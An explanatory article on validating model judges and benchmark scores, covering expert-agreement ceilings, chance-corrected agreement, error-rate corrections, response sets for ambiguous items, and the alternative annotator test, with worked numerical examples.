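Researchers often treat agreement between people as the highest accuracy a model could reach. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) draws a "human agreement ceiling" at about 0.7 on a chart of medical evaluations. However, it describes only some of the systems as falling below that line, whereas all of them would fall below a real ceiling.

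In the research-report benchmark by Lv and colleagues, two experts who compared the same pair of reports agreed 71.4% of the time. The researchers trained a model to write weighted criteria for each question. A model judge then scored both reports on every criterion, and the report with the higher weighted average counted as the predicted choice. These predictions matched the experts' majority choice 65.7% of the time. That looks close to the limit set by expert agreement, which is 5.7 points higher.

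As with the repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the real limit depends on whether disagreement is concentrated in toss-ups or spread over all the pairs. Imagine a perfect predictor that always knows which report most experts would prefer if we could ask all of them. The benchmark checks it against the majority of only three experts, who will sometimes land on the other side. There are two extreme possibilities:

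| | Disagreement sits in toss-ups | Disagreement is spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| What the pairs are like | 57% divide experts 50 to 50; the rest are unanimous | Every pair divides experts 83 to 17 |
| Two experts agree | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Perfect predictor matches one expert | 71% | 83% |
| Perfect predictor matches the majority of three | 71% | 92% |

In the toss-up case, the predictor gets half of the 57% wrong, or 29% of all pairs. In the even case, each expert sides with the larger group with probability p = 0.83, because 0.83² + 0.17² is about 0.714. The majority of three sides with that group with probability

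p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.92

Any other mixture of easy and hard pairs with the same agreement falls between 71% and 92%.

The same 65.7% score then means different things in the two cases. In the toss-up case, the model picks the better report in 87% of the pairs where one report is better. In the even case, it picks the side most experts would take only 69% of the time, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. The score also has a margin of error of about four points, because Lv and colleagues set aside a tenth of their 5,651 pairs for testing.

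The benchmark's three votes per pair can't show which case is closer to the truth, because with three forced choices the agreement rate determines the share of unanimous pairs, which is 57% in both cases. Five votes would be enough, because experts would split three to two on 36% of the pairs in the toss-up case and on 20% in the even case. If five experts voted on each of a few hundred pairs, the difference would be clear, and developers would know whether to work on the model or on the questions.

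### Checking a model judge against people

The same ambiguity affects the model judges that have replaced annotators in many benchmarks. Researchers usually check a judge by counting how often it agrees with people, but some don't check at all. In the healthcare review, 13 of 49 studies used no human experts, and the median study used three.

Simple agreement can make a useless judge look good. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges and warn that exact-match agreement overstates their ability to tell answers apart because it doesn't correct for chance. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports an example from BLiMP, a grammar benchmark made of sentence pairs. Only 5.5% of the pairs had a problem, so a judge that approved everything would agree with people about 94.5% of the time. Language models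 that checked the pairs agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of them, about as often as a panel of five people did. But the models found only 9% to 20% of the problem pairs, while a single person found 47%.

It is more informative to measure the two kinds of mistake separately, and the results can then correct a benchmark score. Suppose that a judge passes 90% of the answers that people call good and wrongly passes 30% of the bad ones. It passes 60% of a new model's answers. The share that is really good is

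(0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 50%

The correction assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on the new model's answers as on the answers used to check the judge. A judge that is lenient towards its own writing style would break that assumption. The human labels also have to be right, because mistakes in them affect the 90% and 30% figures.

### When several answers are reasonable

A forced choice is also a problem when an annotator finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable but has to pick one, as Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They propose asking for a response set, in which the annotator ticks every answer that could be right.

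Consider one travel plan and the question "Is this helpful?" People and two model judges answer it many times:

| | Only "yes" is reasonable | Both are | Only "no" is | Answers "yes" when forced | Accepts "no" as reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 40% | 20% | 70% | 60% |
| Judge X | 40% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Judge Y | 70% | 0% | 30% | 70% | 30% |

Judge X identifies the same ambiguity as people do, but answers "no" when both answers are reasonable, while people usually answer "yes". Judge Y identifies no ambiguity. On forced choices, Y matches people perfectly and X matches them poorly, so a standard check would select Y. If the developer then uses Y to find plans that many users could reasonably call unhelpful, Y will miss half of the objections.

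Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters by having five commercial language models rate the toxicity of online comments. The judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by allowing for ambiguity. Toxicity may be more open to interpretation than some other criteria, so the loss could be smaller for those.

Researchers can't tell from forced choices alone which situation a project is in, because very different response sets produce the same 70%. To find out, they can collect response sets for a sample of items, or add a "maybe" option and tell annotators to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Without that instruction, some annotators will use "maybe" for ambiguity and others to avoid a decision, as happens with ties. The researchers' calculations assume that all annotators are equally error-prone and resolve ambiguity in the same way, which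 is doubtful given the records of real annotators.

### Replacing one annotator at a time

The alternative annotator test, which Nitay Calderon and colleagues introduced in 2025, drops the idea of a single correct label. It asks whether the model judge represents the group at least as well as one of its members does:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. On each item, compare the model's label and that person's label with the labels of everyone else.
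3. Test whether the model comes at least as close as the person, with a small allowance because the model is cheaper.
4. Repeat this for every annotator. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

A model can pass more easily when individual annotators are noisy. In the even case from the research reports, a model that always picked the more popular report would match an expert 83% of the time, while the experts match each other only 71% of the time. In the toss-up case, the model would match an expert only as often as the experts match each other.

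The test needs several people who judge the same items, but large projects often divide the work so that few annotators label the same items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It compares agreement within an all-human panel to agreement within a panel where a model supplies some of the labels, and tests whether the mixed panel is worse by more than an acceptable margin. About 100 items are often enough. Whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the model or prompt, so a model that has passed on one task still needs testing on the next.

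The acceptable margin should take panel size into account, because a larger panel hides more of the model's disagreement with people. Suppose people agree with each other 70% of the time and with the model 64% of the time. If the model replaces one of three annotators, two of the three possible pairs include it, and average agreement falls to 66%. If it replaces one of five, four of the ten pairs include it, and agreement falls only to 67.6%. With a margin of three points, the same model would fail on the small panel and pass on the large one.

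*AltRA-Test* can't detect mistakes that the model shares with people, so researchers still need to include some answers with known errors.
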